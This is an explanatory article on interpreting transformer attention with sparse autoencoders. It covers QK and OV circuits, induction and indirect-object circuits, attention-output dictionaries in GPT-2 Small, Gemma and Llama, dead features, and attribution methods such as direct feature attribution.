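# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and feature-based explanations of attention patterns

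## Attention heads and sparse autoencoders

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It alternates between multi-layer perceptron layers, or MLPs, which process each token position separately, and attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

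Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its output. They have two ways of explaining attention in terms of features, which are directions in the network's internal space that ideally each represent one concept. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into a few features, on the outputs of an attention layer. They can also use features to explain the attention weights that a head assigns.

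### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so that after $L$ layers the vector is a plain sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

A final matrix turns this sum into one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

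*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head works in far fewer, often 64 or 128. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer reads it. This step is close to linear for a fixed input, and the equations here omit it, as do those in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

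### One attention head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, where a head writes, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at a position $j \le i$, which the head can read from.

1. Three learned matrices produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. The dot product of query and key gives the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. Some papers drop the square root.
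3. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head adds up the values in those proportions: $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
5. An output matrix $W_O$ maps $z_i$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there.

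Most implementations concatenate the $z$ vectors of all the heads and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's $z$ vector by its own block of the matrix and summing the results, so heads in one layer act independently and additively. An attention output SAE decomposes the concatenated vector.

### Where to attend and what to copy

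Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score, and those of value and output into the last two steps, leaves two expressions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

An attention head's QK circuit sets where the head attends, and its OV circuit sets what the head copies from there. The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either residual-stream vector when the other is held fixed. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. Feature-based explanations of attention patterns use this split. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out a complication in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*: in models with rotary position embeddings, a common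 way of encoding word order, the matrices in the score also depend on the two positions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer models in which a single head helped to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit made "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit made an attended "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the two circuits are separate, the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

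Because the two circuits are separable, researchers can study one while holding the other fixed. To freeze an attention pattern, they run the model once, record every $A_{ij}$, and treat those weights as constants. The head's output then becomes a linear function of the residual stream, and each source token contributes one term to a sum. In an attention-only model, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

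Freezing attention patterns leaves them unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, froze attention patterns to draw graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt. One prompt was the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affected where heads attended, which the graph leaves out.

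### Why single neurons and heads are hard to read

Neurons, the individual coordinates inside an MLP layer, are hard to use as units for explaining a network because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for such work, also perform several unrelated tasks.

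The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

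Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable if features are rare, because two seldom occur together and a threshold can remove faint readings. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so larger spaces can fit many more features.

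It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with room for every feature, and that the methods below can find readable features even where there is no superposition. Finding readable features is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Some researchers suspect that a single piece of attention behaviour can similarly be spread over several heads, which is called attention superposition.

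### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, a computer can search for a set of directions that rebuilds a model's activations from a few pieces each. This is dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to do it. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

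ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features can be exactly off. The decoder holds one direction $d_i$ for each feature and adds them up in proportion to their activations:

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b}_{\hat{x}} \; + \; \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features miss. The equation holds however large the error is. The dictionary usually has more features than the space it describes has dimensions. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

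Training minimises two quantities at once, the squared reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty uses the sum of activations as a substitute for the number of active features, because that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training can't minimize it. Researchers report its average per token as L0. Designers usually fix every $d_i$ at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity. The penalty also reduces the activations of features that are present. Later designs avoid this, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest activations or learning a threshold for each feature.

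An SAE is trained without labels. People or another language model name its features afterwards by reading the passages on which each is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than those found by comparable methods, and that finding them took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original model.

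Feature names can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a problem they call absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. They also report that retraining the same SAE from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. An SAE gives one workable way to decompose an activation, and there are probably others. Showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and checking how the output changes.

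A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like a sparse autoencoder's, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to imitate MLP layers. The strength of the direct connection between two transcoder features at the same position is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, so it is the same on every input.

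### Induction

Researchers often test these methods on two behaviours because they already know a good deal about the attention heads that produce them. The simpler behaviour is induction. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, later, "Harry" again. An induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter", the token that followed the first "Harry", and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

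Induction takes two heads in different layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the residual stream at "Potter" also carries "Harry". The induction head in the second layer builds its key from that copied information and its query from the current token. When the current token is a second "Harry", the query matches the key at "Potter", so the attention score there is high and the OV circuit copies "Potter" forward. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token in the text and does nothing.

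In a further test on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, the induction heads still attended to the right places.

### The indirect-object task

The second test involves more heads. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that has not yet come up twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small does this. Over 100,000 such sentences the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with its logit ahead of the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. They traced most of the work to 26 heads. The main groups act in this order:

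| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous-token | the token after the first "John" | first "John" | information about "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | the token after the first "John" | the same kind of signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | last token | second "John" | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
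| Name-mover | last token | "Mary" | "Mary" as the next token |

The evidence came from path patching, in which Wang and colleagues ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's contribution, along a chosen route, with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads along the route into the name-movers' queries, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads carry separate signals for which name and which position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect.

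The account also predicts that repeating both names should cause errors, because the model relies on detecting which name is repeated. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

To check the whole circuit, they kept its heads and replaced every other head's output with an average. The reduced model retained 87% of the logit difference. The circuit did worse on a harder test, in which an automated search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original difference. Redundancy also complicates the analysis. Knocking out all three name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

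### Two questions

A circuit of heads like this one leaves open two questions that feature-based methods address. The first is what an attention layer wrote. Wang and colleagues could show that a position signal exists and matters, but not how the induction heads produce it. Identifying the head that sent a signal does not show what the signal contains, especially when the same head does other jobs elsewhere.

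The second is why a head attended where it did. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they do not understand. The same problem arises in larger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and a graph drawn with frozen attention patterns traces the answer directly back to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues observe that this does not explain why the model attended to that token rather than another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the tools for answering such questions as lacking.

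## Features found in attention-layer outputs

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, and one layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. Google later trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of much larger models.

### The attention output SAE

At every token position, Kissane and colleagues join the $z$ vectors of all $H$ heads in a layer end to end:

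$$z_{\text{cat}} = \left[\, z^{(1)},\, z^{(2)},\, \dots,\, z^{(H)} \,\right]$$

Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, so $z_{\text{cat}}$ has 768 dimensions, as many as the residual stream. An attention output SAE decomposes this vector:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(z_{\text{cat}})\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z_{\text{cat}})$$

The activations $f_i$, directions $d_i$, constant $b$ and error $\varepsilon$ are defined as in any sparse autoencoder. Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 features, or 32 for each dimension of the input. Each took one night to train on a single GPU.

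Kissane and colleagues trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$, the concatenated head outputs, rather than on $W_O z_{\text{cat}}$, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Because $W_O$ is linear, they expected to find the same features at either site. They chose $z_{\text{cat}}$ because each head occupies a separate block of it. Each feature direction therefore divides into one slice per head, and the lengths of the slices suggest which heads write the feature. This information disappears after $W_O$ is applied, because all the heads then write into the same dimensions.

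Another option would have been to train a separate autoencoder for each head. Such an autoencoder would miss any feature that several heads write together, since each head's vector would hold only part of it. A joint dictionary can represent both shared features and those of a single head, by keeping the other heads' slices close to zero in the single-head case.

### How well the features reconstruct the output

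A useful dictionary needs few active features per token, which L0 measures, and its reconstruction has to preserve what the model does. To test the second requirement, Kissane and colleagues ran the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real $z_{\text{cat}}$. They then measured the model's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered compares the damage with that from replacing the vector with zeros:

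$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, replacing the layer's output with zeros raises it to 3.5, and replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.1. The reconstruction then recovers 80% of the loss added by the zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The score depends on how much the zeros raise the loss, so it is a poor basis for comparing different parts of a network.

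Kissane and colleagues reported these results, with layers numbered from zero:

| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
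| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

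The interpretability percentages come from 30 randomly chosen features per layer, which two of the authors examined. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 passages where it was most active and in random passages where it was less active. With so few features, most of the differences between layers could be due to chance, but the gap between layers 4 and 8 is too large for that. The intervals cover only sampling error, and the authors acknowledge that they may have counted too many or too few features as interpretable. The percentages also exclude features that almost never activate.

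Gemma-2B has about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, and its autoencoder did worse on all three measures. It used 90 features per token and still recovered less of the loss than the autoencoder for any GPT-2 Small layer. This result doesn't establish a trend, because it comes from one layer of one model and the autoencoder was trained with a somewhat different loss function.

### Feature families

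Three kinds of feature turned up in every model that Kissane and colleagues studied:

- **Induction features** are active when a particular token should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text.
- **Local context features** are active for a short stretch with a clear end. One is active inside questions that start with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark.
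- **High-level context features** can stay active for most of a text. One is active in passages about pets and raises the probability of words such as "dog" and "canine".

All three depend on information from earlier tokens, as expected, since attention layers move information between positions. The local and high-level examples are simple enough to check with crude rules. For the "Which" feature, the rule marked the ten tokens after each "Which", stopping at punctuation. For the pets feature, it marked everything after a word from a handmade list. Both features matched their rules well when strongly active and less well when weakly active.

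GPT-2 Small also has families of features that were not found in the two-layer model. Some features in layer 3 are active on repeated tokens. Some in layer 9 continue sequences, for example by promoting "17" after an item numbered 16. Later layers have features that predict a name from earlier in the text, and others that make an earlier token less likely to appear again. These families match behaviors that researchers had already found by studying individual heads, which is some evidence that the dictionaries reflect real structure in the model.

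A more surprising layer 9 feature predicts "half" in phrases such as "three and a half". The obvious way to do this is to check for two conditions at once, a number and an "and" after it, which Kissane and colleagues would have expected an MLP layer to do.

### The "board" feature

Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be wrong, so Kissane and colleagues tested a few in more detail. One feature in GELU-2L seemed to represent "the token 'board' is next by induction". If a text contains "blackboard", split into the tokens "black" and "board", the feature should be active when "black" appears again.

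They wrote a simple program, which they call a proxy, that marks every repeat of a token that earlier came directly before "board". They then checked whether the feature is active at the marked places, and whether the places where it is active are marked.

To test specificity, they checked whether the proxy also marked the places where the feature was active. At high activations it nearly always did. At low activations there were many false positives, where the feature was active but the proxy marked nothing. They suggest three reasons for these. The proxy missed some looser cases of induction. The dictionary had only 16,384 features for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so concepts without their own feature may appear as mixtures of several others. Superposition would also produce faint activations through interference. They did not measure how much each reason contributes.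 Most of the feature's total activation came from genuine "board" cases.

To test sensitivity, the researchers looked for places that the proxy marked but where the feature was off. They found 68 in a million tokens and read them all. In each one, the pattern was technically present but "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because the text gave stronger evidence for another token. In one block of program code, for example, "on" comes before "Board" once and then repeatedly before other words, such as "Challenge" and "Offer". An induction mechanism that uses all this evidence should not predict "Board" there, so the feature followed the model's likely prediction more closely than the proxy did. However, the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the misses, and the miss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many times the pattern occurred.

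Two tests supported the interpretation that the feature represents induction specifically for "board". In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the feature was active only where "board" came next, which is evidence against it representing induction in general. It was inactive at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", even though the model confidently predicts "board" there. It became active when an earlier mention of a chalkboard made the same prediction a case of induction.

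The feature also affects the model's output as expected. Its direction raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other token. Removing the feature on a sample of 10 million tokens increased the loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

They then searched the same dictionary for similar features, selected 586 that draw mostly on the model's main induction head, and identified the token that each one promotes most. They counted a feature as an induction feature if, in more than 60% of a sample of passages, it was inactive before that token's first appearance in a pair and active before later repeats. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features. The family made up about 5% of the live dictionary. If a model needs a separate induction feature for every token in its vocabulary, a dictionary must be very large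 to cover them all.

### Dictionaries for larger models

Several groups have since released attention-output dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides autoencoders for every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Its attention dictionaries have about 16,000 to 131,000 features and, like those in the earlier 2024 work, were trained on the joined head outputs before the output matrix $W_O$. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features, trained on the attention layer's output after $W_O$.

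*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on 19 December. Every layer has attention-output dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Each dictionary also has a version adapted to the chat-tuned model.

These releases show that the method can run at scale, but they offer less evidence on whether the features remain interpretable. McDougall and colleagues report interpretability scores only for residual-stream features. The scores measure how well a language model can predict where a feature is active from its description. Nobody has published a check like the 2024 one for the attention outputs of the 27-billion-parameter model in that paper, so any claim that those features are interpretable extrapolates from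 smaller models and other parts of the network.

Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing an attention output with its autoencoder reconstruction raised the model's loss less than replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction, although the autoencoders missed about the same share of the variance in both. They attribute the difference to the small part of the residual stream that one attention layer contributes, which makes even a large error in the layer's output a small error in the whole stream. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has captured what the layer does.

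They also found that attention outputs become harder to reconstruct as a text goes on. The reconstruction error is close to zero at the start, rises quickly over the first few tokens and levels off after about 100. They suspect this is because attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on. Dictionaries that look accurate on very short prompts may be less accurate on ordinary text.

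### Dead features

Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs are prone to having many features that never activate. These dead features use memory and computing time but explain nothing.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect the problem to the shape of the data. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each site, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they calculated the effective rank:

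$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\!\left( -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \right)$$

Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors varies across directions, ranging from close to 1 when nearly all the variation lies along one direction to the number of dimensions when the vectors vary equally in all of them. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This held across GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions of the attention output were enough to recover 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs and the residual stream each needed more than 95%.

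They then trained autoencoders with the same settings on attention outputs and on the residual stream. These are the results for dictionaries of 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, in a model with 4,096 dimensions:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank, attention output | Dead features, attention output | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead features, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
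| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

They attribute dead features to starting training from random directions, many of which point largely into parts of the space where attention outputs hardly vary. Moving the starting directions into the 768 dimensions with the most variation reduced the average number of dead features in layer 15 from 16,144 to 4, at an L0 of 50. For a dictionary of a million features, the same change together with a different optimiser reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

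Reviving dead features improves the reconstruction only slightly. In layer 15, the normalised error fell from 0.334 to 0.317, about 5%, although nearly half the dictionary's features were revived. In layer 7, an older method that adds a penalty for dead features left only 98 dead, while the new starting directions left 5,308 dead but gave a lower error. The number of live features is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality.

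The cause of dead features is still uncertain. Wang, Ge and colleagues report a strong correlation with effective rank but have not resolved the mechanism. Their results show that rank can't be the only factor, since the residual stream has nearly the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23 but very different shares of dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures. It attributes the difference to outliers that shift the average activation away from zero. Features that point away from that average start with negative inputs on every example, so ReLU keeps them at zero and they receive no training signal.

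The two explanations are compatible. Wang, Ge and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing effective rank, so such a shift would not affect their measure even if it contributed to the dead features they counted.

They trained after the output matrix $W_O$ and found that it further compresses the heads' joint output into fewer dimensions. The sites before and after the matrix may contain the same features, as Kissane and colleagues expected, but they are not equally easy to train on, because low effective rank should be less of a problem before the matrix.

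### Usefulness in circuit graphs

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tested whether readable features from attention outputs help explain how a model reaches an answer. They trained autoencoders on these outputs and again found readable features, including ones for induction and for continuing sequences. They then added these features to their graphs of how features influence one another on a prompt. The existing graphs used only cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs across several layers.

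In the existing graphs, a connection between two token positions combines every path through the attention heads of the layers in between. Adding attention features shows which layer moved the information and where, and gives researchers a feature to inspect at each step. But Jermyn and colleagues found the additions only "moderately useful", less so than they had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. This makes sense if a head mostly copies information, because what arrives at the later position will then look much like what was at the earlier one.

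The team prefers multi-token transcoders, which learn both what information moves and between which positions. An attention output SAE shows a feature's activation only at the position where the heads write, and the heads that produce the feature vary from prompt to prompt. The SAE is easier to train because it needs only one position's activations at a time. The team presents all this as preliminary, to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and judges usefulness from experience rather than a measured comparison.

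A more basic limit is that the autoencoder is trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$, a weighted sum computed after the attention pattern is already set. The "board" feature can show that a head copied "board" forward, but not how the head's query and key led it to attend to that token. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a model answering a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the answers and all of the interesting reasoning is in selecting which one.

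## Tracing an output feature to heads and source tokens

An active feature in an attention output SAE shows what a layer wrote at one token, but the layer has many heads, and each can read from many earlier tokens. Kissane and colleagues traced features to the heads that produced them and the tokens those heads took them from. They used these attributions to study GPT-2 Small, then checked several of their findings with experiments that don't involve SAEs.

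### Head attribution

A feature's decoder direction $d_i$ consists of one slice per head, $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,H}$. Head attribution is the length of one slice as a share of the total:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

A feature's scores add up to one across the heads in its layer. They depend only on the SAE's weights, so a researcher can compute them without running the model on any text, then list the features with the highest scores for a given head. Kissane and colleagues used these scores to pick candidate induction features in GELU-2L, taking every feature that scored at least 0.6 for head 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero).

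Slice lengths are only a rough guide to which heads produce a feature. Suppose a unit-length direction has one head's slice of length 0.9 and eleven other slices of about 0.13 each. The first head accounts for 81% of the squared length, but its score is only 0.38 because the eleven short slices have a greater total length. The score is also the same on every prompt, although different heads may produce the feature on different prompts. It has no sign, so it can't show whether a head is pushing the feature's activation down. The slices correspond to the heads' vectors before multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$, which can shrink one head's contribution and enlarge another's.

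### Direct feature attribution

Direct feature attribution, or DFA, uses the model's activations on a particular prompt. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_i$ with the joined head outputs, plus a bias. The encoder weights also divide into one slice per head, so the dot product is a sum over heads:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_{i,k} \cdot z^{(k)} + b_i$$

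Each term is one head's contribution, which gives DFA by head. A head's output is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token that it can attend to. For head $k$ writing at position $t$, the contribution therefore splits again, into DFA by source position:

$$w_{i,k} \cdot z^{(k)}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{(k)}_{ts} \left( w_{i,k} \cdot v^{(k)}_s \right)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2.2 and the bias is zero. Head A contributes 1.8, head B contributes 0.5, and the remaining heads contribute a total of −0.1. Head A places 0.9 of its attention on one token, and that token's value vector has a dot product of 2.0 with head A's slice of the encoder weights, so the token contributes 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The tokens that share the other 0.1 of head A's attention contribute nothing. DFA therefore attributes 1.8 of the feature's 2.2 activation to that one token through head A.

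The calculation treats the attention weight of 0.9 as fixed. If a different query had lowered it to 0.3, head A would have contributed 0.6 and the feature's activation would have been 1.0. The calculation therefore attributes none of the activation to tokens that affected the feature only through the query or the key.

The "board" induction feature in GELU-2L illustrates both the use of DFA and this gap. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 explained 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Source tokens that were "board" accounted for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% of it where the activation was above 5. So head 1.6 copies "board" forward, as expected of an induction head.

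But induction also needs a previous-token head, which acts through the induction head's key, and DFA has no term for the key. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, an earlier account of the same research, identified this head as head 0.2 and found that its output was necessary for the feature. It used activation patching, which swaps activations between a prompt where the feature is active and an altered prompt where it isn't.

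DFA by source position can give a simple answer even when DFA by head doesn't. For the feature that is active in questions starting with "Which", three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance. But across all heads, "Which" source tokens explained more than half of the variance, and over 95% where the activation was above 2, so the contributing heads were mostly moving the same information.

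### Following a feature through earlier layers

The residual stream at a source token is a sum of earlier layers' outputs, so the attribution can continue backwards. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive DFA. They freeze the attention patterns and also the rescaling that the model applies before each layer, which makes every step linear:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some position, and use DFA to find the source token that contributes most.
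2. Break the residual stream at that token into features, using a second SAE trained on the residual stream, and compute how much each one contributes.
3. Choose one of these residual-stream features and split its activation into contributions from the token embedding, the position embedding and every earlier attention and MLP layer.
4. Break an earlier attention layer's output into the features of its own SAE, choose one, and start again with the source token as the new destination.

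In the second step, a residual-stream feature $r$ with direction $d_r$ contributes this amount through head $k$, leaving out the frozen rescaling:

$$A^{(k)}_{ts} \; f_r(x_s) \left( w_{i,k} \cdot W_V^{(k)} d_r \right)$$

The recursion can show that an MLP layer contributed to a feature, but it can't continue to that layer's inputs. An MLP is nonlinear, so its output isn't a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. For example, a ReLU outputs 1 when given the sum of −1 and 2, but 0 and 2 when given each separately, so there is no single correct way to divide the 1 between them.

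One example is the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". At the last token, the top attention feature in layer 10 received contributions of 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back further from "is" led to a layer 2 attention feature that is active on tokens following "Dave". The model seems to have moved information about the name to "is" and then to the last token.

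That trace covers only part of the computation. Of the 0.52 from "is", the largest part, 0.13, came from the residual-stream SAE's error, which has no interpretation. The residual-stream feature that the trace followed contributed 0.06. The largest contribution to that feature, 3.14, came from the layer 5 MLP, where the method stops. The layer 2 attention contributed 2.61. Recursive DFA finds candidate paths quickly, but choosing a feature to follow discards the others.

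### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Head attribution also works in the other direction, from a head to its features. For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest scores, looked at the passages that activate them, and judged whether the features were related:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 10% |
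| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 3% |
| More mixed | 118 | 82% |

Their estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic includes every head except the first 14. If heads with only one or two stray features out of ten are also excluded, the share falls to about 85%.

The features became more abstract towards the middle of the model. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. Layers 4 to 9 had heads for groups of related verbs, phrases that give reasons and comparisons of size. The last layer returned mostly to grammar. The survey also found apparent roles that were new to the authors, such as copying prepositions from earlier in the text (head 8.1). Its descriptions of previously studied heads, including the induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, were consistent with earlier research.

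The top SAE features of head 10.2 suggested that this polysemantic head both copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. To test this without SAEs, they wrote a set of prompts for each job and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head on both sets.

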